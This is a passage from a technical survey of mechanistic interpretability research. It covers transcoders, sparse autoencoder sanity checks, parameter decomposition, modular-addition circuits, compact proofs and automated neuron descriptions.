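Single-layer transcoders can go wrong too. Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal that publishes much of Anthropic's interpretability research, discusses a toy network that computes the absolute value of each input number as

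|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the same list of ten numbers kept appearing in the data, a transcoder could reduce its active features from ten to one by memorising the list. Its outputs would still be right for that list, but it would have replaced a calculation with a memory.

*fmxcoders* examined crosscoders, a related kind of sparse dictionary designed to find features shared across layers. The average feature effectively depended on only one or two layers, although its weights were spread evenly over all layers.

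In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual measures of quality can detect bad features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features, found 43%.

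They then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, the feature directions could not change. In another, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
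|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was initially at right angles to it. However, Korznikov and colleagues describe the completely frozen versions as competitive too.

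The California swap is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. It is much weaker evidence that the Texas features are the units Haiku computes with, because largely random features also passed an editing test. Those features came from sparse autoencoders, however, so the result doesn't directly show that Haiku's features are arbitrary.

### Dividing the weights

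A transcoder is a different network from the one it explains, so it can learn a different mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid a substitute and divide the model's own weights. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split each of its 24 attention and MLP matrices into simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c · V_cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of its input with a read direction, V_c, and adds that multiple of a write direction, U_c, to the output. If V_c = (1, 0) and U_c = (2, 1), the input (3, 5) gives a dot product of 3, so the piece adds 3 · (2, 1) = (6, 3) to the output. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also separate computations in superposition.

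Any matrix has endless divisions of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with four properties:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. A remainder matrix holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- The model's output stays the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, wholly or partly.
- Each piece is simple. Being rank-one ensures part of this, and a penalty on pieces that are needed too often discourages a piece from combining unrelated jobs.

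A second network uses the model's activations to assign each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every word. Judging by its published dimensions, this network has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It is a black box, but anyone can test its ratings by removing the pieces it rates as unneeded.

During training, the method multiplies each piece by

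m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and the output should stay the same.

### Why the removals are adversarial

Removing all the unneeded pieces at once and checking the output can hide errors, though it would be easier. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. The test would therefore pass even if the importance network had wrongly rated both as unneeded.

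A useless explanation would also pass the easy test. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training text that by itself makes the model give the right output for that text, and rate the piece as unneeded for all other texts. Keeping only the needed piece would always reproduce the output, but the pieces would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. The stricter requirement rules this out because the pieces for other texts might remain switched on and spoil the output. If a decomposition meets the requirement, explanations of separate texts can be combined, since keeping all the pieces needed for either text will reproduce the output for both.

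A thousand unneeded pieces have 2^1000 possible combinations, too many to test. *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, an earlier method, tried random combinations, which can miss the worst cases. For example, with 100 cancelling pairs of +1 and −1, removing pieces at random typically changes the total by about 7, while removing every +1 and keeping every −1 changes it by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversarial search, which uses gradients to adjust the values of r and make the output as wrong as possible. Training then improves the decomposition against these attacks. Stochastic parameter decomposition and its predecessor, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, had mainly dealt with toy models.

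The result had 9,972 pieces in regular use, and an average of 205 of them were needed at each word. The table gives the model's loss under different removals. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
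| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

So with only the needed pieces, the model performs about as well as it did early in its training. The decomposition also withstands only limited attacks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an attacker could add up tiny effects of circuits that hardly matter, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

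### Pieces compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. When the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer, the pieces did less damage to the model's predictions than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. But the pieces had an advantage, because they had been trained to reproduce the model's final output.

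The pieces were no longer clearly better when the transcoders were also trained for the final output. One set of transcoders, trained on the original model's undisturbed activity, raised the loss by about 0.23 when tested on that activity with 16 active features per layer, compared with 0.42 for the pieces. But when each transcoder received the errors of the ones before it, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all the tests. Transcoders trained with the errors present failed when tested without them, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes.

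The pieces were also less prone to splitting than transcoder features. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when the number available was increased up to eightfold, while the transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. In a small single-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method from different random starting points and measured how closely the resulting directions matched. The usual transcoders were more consistent.

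| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Pieces, read directions | 0.52 |
| Pieces, write directions | 0.48 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained for the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained for the final output | 0.35 |

When both directions were taken together, whole pieces matched at only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the four requirements don't determine a unique set of pieces, just as the usual criteria didn't determine a unique circuit in a tiny network.

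### Attention spread over several heads

Because the method works on any weight matrix, it can divide attention layers as well. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between words, the score that decides how much word i attends to word j is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score(i, j) = Σ (V_c · x_i) · (U_c · U_d) · (V_d · x_j)

where c is a piece of the query matrix, d is a piece of the key matrix, and x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two words. Each term is one pair's contribution.

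In the model's second layer, one pair was responsible for much of the attention to recent words. Its effect was strongest in a single head, which a researcher studying whole heads would have called a previous-token head, but the pair also acted in other heads. Ablating the pair's query piece sharply reduced attention to recent words, whereas ablating most other query pieces hardly changed the average attention pattern. A head can therefore be the wrong unit to study, because it contains many pieces and one piece can act in several heads.

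Anthropic's researchers have since extended attribution graphs to attention, but according to Bushnaq and colleagues, the extension doesn't identify units spread over several attention heads.

### How the small model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues again used adversarial removals to search for the pieces needed for this prediction, and found 150. They then drew an attribution graph and followed its two strongest routes.

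One route begins at "princess", where pieces in the first MLP layer respond to the word. An attention piece in the last layer then passes the next word, "lost", the information that the person is female. When the researchers ablated the attention piece that writes this information, the model's top prediction became "his". The other route begins at "lost", where pieces in the MLP layers detect a verb and raise the probability that a pronoun such as "her" comes next.

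An easier search removed all the other pieces at once. It found only six pieces, which were almost exactly the main ones on these two routes. The table gives the probability of "her" under each kind of removal.

| Treatment of all other pieces | 150 pieces | 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Kept at random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Kept at the worst strengths found | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

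The six-piece circuit leaves out whatever stops the model from predicting other words, yet it looks excellent by the usual test. It even predicts "her" more confidently than the full model, and it also works for "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, because the searches that found them used the easier kind of removal. Some tests of the GPT-2 name circuit gave scores well over 100%, which may have a similar cause.

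For "The prince lost", the search found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The easier search again found six. Running the princess sentence with only the six prince pieces made the model predict "his", so the model may use "his" by default and switch only when it detects a woman. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out what most of the pieces in the larger circuits do.

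### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has a known job, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third MLP layer that the model needs mainly after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction:

W′ = W − U · Vᵀ + β · u · Vᵀ

Here u is the direction that raises the logit of the letter "o", and β sets the strength. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Putting an "o" after every colon would have ruined ordinary text, so the edit depended on the piece distinguishing emoticons from other uses of the same characters.

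The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the neighbouring words less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers also chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them. The edit confirms what this piece does, but it isn't yet a better way to change a model than LoRA when examples are plentiful.

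### What each method explains

| | Circuit tracing | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four layers, 67 million weights |
| Parts | 30 million features that imitate the MLP layers | About 10,000 pieces of the actual weights |
| Attention patterns | Copied from the original run | Divided into contributions from pairs of pieces |
| What the parts miss | Error terms, different for each prompt | One remainder for each matrix |

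Circuit tracing helps identify which concepts a large model used to reach an answer. Parameter decomposition can connect a step in the computation to the weights that perform it, including attention weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues have shown this only for a model far smaller than any in commercial use.

Both studies present their circuits as attribution graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute a model's output from such a graph without the model itself. Each arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but doesn't give a rule for calculating the second part from the first.

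In their graphs, the strength of an arrow depends on a gradient, which can be misleading. Suppose B = min(A, 1) and A is 5. A small change to A leaves B at 1, so the gradient is zero and A appears to have no influence in the graph. But setting A to 0 would reduce B to 0. Attention can level off in the same way when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word.

The arrows in Haiku's graphs add up exactly, but only because the local replacement model takes its attention patterns and error terms from the original model's run on the same prompt, so the original model must be run again for each new prompt.

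The pieces have the advantage of belonging to the original network, so they can run in it without a substitute. But a description of how they combine is still missing. Several pieces can feed the same MLP neuron, whose output isn't simply the sum of what each would produce alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but have not yet written down the function that any of the model's MLP layers computes.

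## A network that does modular addition and the formula for its opaque layer

Bushnaq and colleagues could not yet write down the function that any MLP layer of their language model computes. Researchers have come much closer with small networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

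### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. It had four attention heads, followed by an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the others. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

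The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a sits at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then works as follows:

1. It converts a and b into cosines and sines.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

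   sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

3. It gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

4. It does the same at several other frequencies and adds up the scores.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 30°, which represents 1. The table shows the scores for the frequencies k = 1 and k = 5.

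| Answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second frequency increases its margin over the next-highest answer to 1. When p is 113, a single frequency would give a margin of about 0.0015, and the network mainly used five frequencies.

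### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights between the MLP layer and the scores used almost nothing but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along one of these directions, the MLP layer's activity was approximately

44.6 · cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 · sin(wa)sin(wb)

This is very nearly a multiple of the first formula in step 2. In each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

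They then replaced or removed parts of the network. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer's activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

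The network did slightly better without the activity that the explanation leaves out. That activity is therefore mostly noise, and the formula is a cleaned-up version of what the network computes.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to follow the mechanism during training. They measured the loss of saved versions of the network with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. The wave mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

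### Another way to get the same answers

The formulas in step 2 multiply waves together, and attention can help do this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network whose fixed attention could only add the points for a and b before the MLP layer. With p = 59, the network still learned to answer every pair correctly.

Zhong and colleagues call its method the pizza algorithm and the earlier one the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points:

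cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. On the clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the other side of the centre, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is also 30°. Neurons can double an angle without multiplying waves, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then approximately

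|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the lead of the right answer is much smaller for the second pair. The distance is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. For example, the pairs 9 and 3, and 10 and 4, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 12 and 2, so the network needs other frequencies to tell such pairs apart.

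To test this account, Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock, in that the right answer's lead over the other answers depended much less on the distance between a and b.

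Both networks answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, so a complete table of their answers would not show which method each one uses. Here two networks with identical answers seemed to use different mechanisms, whereas Méloux and colleagues had found many circuits that fit one network. Telling the two networks apart required examining their scores, gradients and internal activity.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with more attention were more likely to use the clock, and wider networks switched to it only at higher levels of attention. But only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

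### One account of both methods

Two reanalyses from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined both kinds of network and networks without attention. In the first MLP layer of every network, the input to most neurons was a wave in a plus a wave in b. Such a neuron is active only for a group of answers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap.

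McCracken and colleagues compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The network's groups have blurred edges, so they call its method an approximate version of the theorem. They also prove how many randomly chosen frequencies, m, are enough:

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

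With at least this many frequencies, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δ · m with probability at least ρ. For p = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For p = 1,000,000, 13 would be enough. This helps explain why the networks can work with so few.

In the second reanalysis, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to that network's MLP neurons formed a filled disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm requires.

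Their own measurements show some differences, though. On a scale where 0 means no difference in where neurons were most active, the fixed-attention and ordinary-attention designs were 0.03 apart, a small but statistically clear gap. Each was 0.17 to 0.20 from a design that receives the two numbers side by side. On the gradient measure that Zhong and colleagues devised to distinguish the two methods, the first two designs were 0.78 apart. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded directly to a wave in a + b, as the clock algorithm predicts.

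The reanalyses therefore weaken the claim that these networks use two unrelated algorithms. At the level of overlapping groups, the networks use the same algorithm, but a description detailed enough to explain how the right answer's lead varies from pair to pair still has to distinguish them.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Nanda and colleagues had identified the waves that entered and left the MLP layer, and Zhong and colleagues had run every input to confirm that the layer doubled the angle, but neither group had shown how its neurons did this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) worked out a formula for the layer in fixed-attention networks with p = 59.

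They found that each neuron worked mainly at one frequency. Its input was a wave in a + b, shifted by some angle φ, and its effect on the score of answer c was a wave in c, shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts of different neurons were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from the distance factor, which is the same for all of them, the neurons at one frequency together compute

Σ_i width_i · ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ_i)] · cos(wc + 2φ_i)

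This is how a student might estimate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its shift φ_i determines where to measure the height of the curve, and the size of its weights determines the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock score, multiplied by ⅔.

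Suppose c is the right answer, a + b is 0, and six neurons have evenly spaced shifts. One rectangle has height 1, two have height −0.25, and three have height 0. Each is 2π/6 ≈ 1.05 wide, so the total area is 0.5 · 1.05 ≈ 0.52. Twelve neurons give 0.72 and 24 give 0.68, while the exact area is 0.67. The real network had 512 neurons for four frequencies, and its average error was between 3% and 5%.

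Yip and colleagues also put an upper limit on this error without running the network on every pair. The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so at a distance x from the point where a neuron measures the height, the curve can differ from the rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these worst cases, along with the small errors in the doubled shifts, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. The limits were between 48% and 70%, far above the real error, because overestimates in some places cancel underestimates in others and the researchers had no fast way to calculate by how much. The limits also apply only to the layer's main nonlinear calculation, so they don't prove that the network always gives the right answer.

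The formula fit some networks better than others. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point and training pairs, 100 had the same main frequency on both sides of every neuron. In 78 of those, the doubled shift held closely at all the main frequencies. Across the 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

Yip and colleagues also found a complication in the pizza account. The clock formula fitted the full network's scores better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though attention was fixed. The cause was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds approximately

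−(π/2) · cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

to the scores, before allowing for the strength of the wave. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term raises the right answer just where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that could do this, but thought they hardly affected the final answer.

More recent work tries to explain why training produces this arrangement. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled and evenly spread shifts in networks without attention. They prove that evenly spread shifts make the neurons' errors cancel, as in a majority vote. In their analysis, several frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and one that started out strong and well aligned comes to dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also proves that even random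 shifts give the right remainder with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

Yip and colleagues took their standard of explanation from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). By that standard, someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its performance with less work than trying every input. A proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy can't be lower than that number. The explanation is better if the program is faster or the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy.

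Gross and colleagues tested this on a different task, picking the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

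| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is 25 percentage points lower. Proofs that simplified the attention calculation further guaranteed only about 30%.

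The guarantee falls because the proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out, much as Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful removals. If the head's attention depended only on the size of each number, ignoring everything else would not weaken the guarantee. This was only approximately true of the real networks, and the closer a network came to it, the better the guarantee from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations produced by other methods, since they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

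### What stands in the way of larger networks

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for explaining a network. Each question has one right answer, a computer can check every question in moments, and the network does no other task. The mathematics needed to describe modular addition, the theory of waves, also already existed.

A small change to the task can make that language hard to find. Earlier researchers who looked for waves in networks that do modular multiplication reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a pattern after relabelling each number by its discrete logarithm, the exponent that a fixed number needs in order to leave that number as its remainder when divided by p. For example, with p = 7 and 3 as the fixed number, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product has the same remainder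 as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers now means adding their exponents, so the clock works again. Nobody knows whether a similar relabelling exists for a task like judging whether a sentence is polite, or what it would be.

Large models may also do similar arithmetic differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, answers questions about hours, days and months. The model uses waves too, and 28 neurons are important for writing them. But it first calculates an ordinary sum in base 10, then converts the result to a time, day or month. The explanation of the small networks does not include that first step.

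The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models is that people have had to write them by hand, and explores whether a crosscoder trained on the model could supply the explanation instead.

Automation would not remove the problem of accumulating errors. Gross and colleagues found that the attention calculation was very close to a simple pattern, and so was each matrix multiplied in it. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. In a network with many layers, such errors would have far more chances to build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that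 there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees.

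## Describing in words or code what an opaque component computes

Few components have a formula like the one for the modular-addition layer. For the rest, researchers write descriptions in ordinary words or short programs, and increasingly have language models write them. Such a description can make three different claims. Take a component that receives the name of a country and returns its capital, unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined":

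| Claim | For this component | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | Names of countries | Try words that fit the description and words that don't |
| What it computes | The capital, except in South America | Compare predicted and actual outputs over the whole range of inputs |
| What it causes | Whatever later components do with the capital | Change its output and see what else changes |

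A description of a component such as "it responds to names of countries" can be true but too vague to predict any of the component's outputs. The full rule for what the component computes predicts every output, but it doesn't show whether later parts of the network use those outputs.

### Functions with known answers

The country function comes from a benchmark that Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in *FIND* (2023). Real networks have no known correct descriptions to check answers against, so the researchers wrote more than 2,000 functions and hid the code from the language model being tested, called the interpreter. The interpreter can run a function on inputs and see the outputs, and must then describe the function.

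The benchmark has 1,000 functions on numbers, such as straight lines and waves. About 15% combine two simpler functions, and 15% have random noise added to the output. Another 15% have a corrupted region where random values replace the normal outputs, and in 15% a small neural network replaces the exact formula. Another 1,000 functions change strings of letters, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter, and 70% of these combine simpler operations.

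The remaining 275 functions work on the meanings of words. Some look up facts, such as a country's capital. Others return a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a word relates to a concept such as road transport. Schwettmann and colleagues used a language model, Vicuna-13B, to compute these functions, so the answer key is only approximately right. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, but words linked to hiking scored only 0.38.

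For numbers and strings, the interpreter writes a program g that should behave like the hidden function f. A numeric program succeeds if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. The scoring of string programs checks for exact matches on ten test inputs. To score a description in words, a second language model reads it and picks which of three input–output pairs fits it best, ten times per function. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

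### Descriptions that miss the exception

South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an interpreter that tried ten countries at random would have about an even chance of missing all of them. It would then report that the function returns a country's capital, which is right for 94% of countries. If it did try Peru and got "undefined", it would still have to find out how far the exception extends. Trying Brazil would show that the exception isn't limited to Spanish-speaking countries, and trying Mexico would show that it doesn't cover all of Latin America.

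For functions with a corrupted region, Schwettmann and colleagues took two of the ten test questions from that region, which gives it more weight than a random sample would. A description that misses the corruption can still get the other eight questions right.

The score for programs can also hide a local mistake. In one published example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 studied a function that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. The agent measured 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but its description put the fall between −6 and 0. The mistake affects only about 12 of the 256 units in the range, so the program's error is about 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1.

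In another example, the hidden concept was road transport. The agent tried dozens of words and decided on "ground transportation vehicles", although "train" had scored only 0.13 in its own tests, compared with 0.98 for "bus".

### Results of the 2023 models

Schwettmann and colleagues tested interpreters in three ways. In the first, an agent chose its own inputs. In the second, the interpreter received ten fixed examples, two related to the function and eight not. In the third, an agent started from those examples and then ran its own experiments.

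| Functions | Scoring | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, agent | Run the program | 33% | 12% | 1% |
| Strings, agent | Run the program | 23% | 13% | 1% |
| Strings, agent | Match examples | 82% | 66% | 33% |
| Concepts, agent | Match examples | 56% | 39% | 34% |
| Concepts, fixed examples | Match examples | 89% | 81% | 61% |
| Concepts, both | Match examples | 89% | 88% | 62% |
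| Facts, agent | Match examples | 78% | 37% | 47% |
| Facts, fixed examples | Match examples | 74% | 64% | 44% |
| Facts, both | Match examples | 92% | 68% | 46% |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends on the scoring, because string functions make up nearly half of the benchmark, and GPT-4 scored 82% on them when describing them in words but 23% when writing code. A vague description is often enough to pick the right input-output pair out of three, but a program has to get every letter of the output right.

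The agents tended to start with common words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving GPT-4 two relevant examples raised its score on concepts from 56% to 89%. Llama 2 often made up the function's outputs instead of running it.

These scores are from 2023 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The newer agents described below worked on parts of real language models, so their results can't be compared with these scores.

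### Explaining neurons by what activates them

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. An explainer model reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each word and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) outline this step in *Automated Interpretability*.
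2. A simulator model sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each word of some test passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the neuron's activations on four words are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 have a correlation of 1 with these activations, because correlation ignores scale. If the simulator also predicts 10 for the second word, the correlation falls to 0.58.

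According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's responses to them.

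A high score is also easier to get than it seems. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, notes that simulation scoring favours descriptions that are too broad over ones that are too narrow. For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show why in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The score used ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a share n of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

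1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

For n = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested a random 300 of them. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron.

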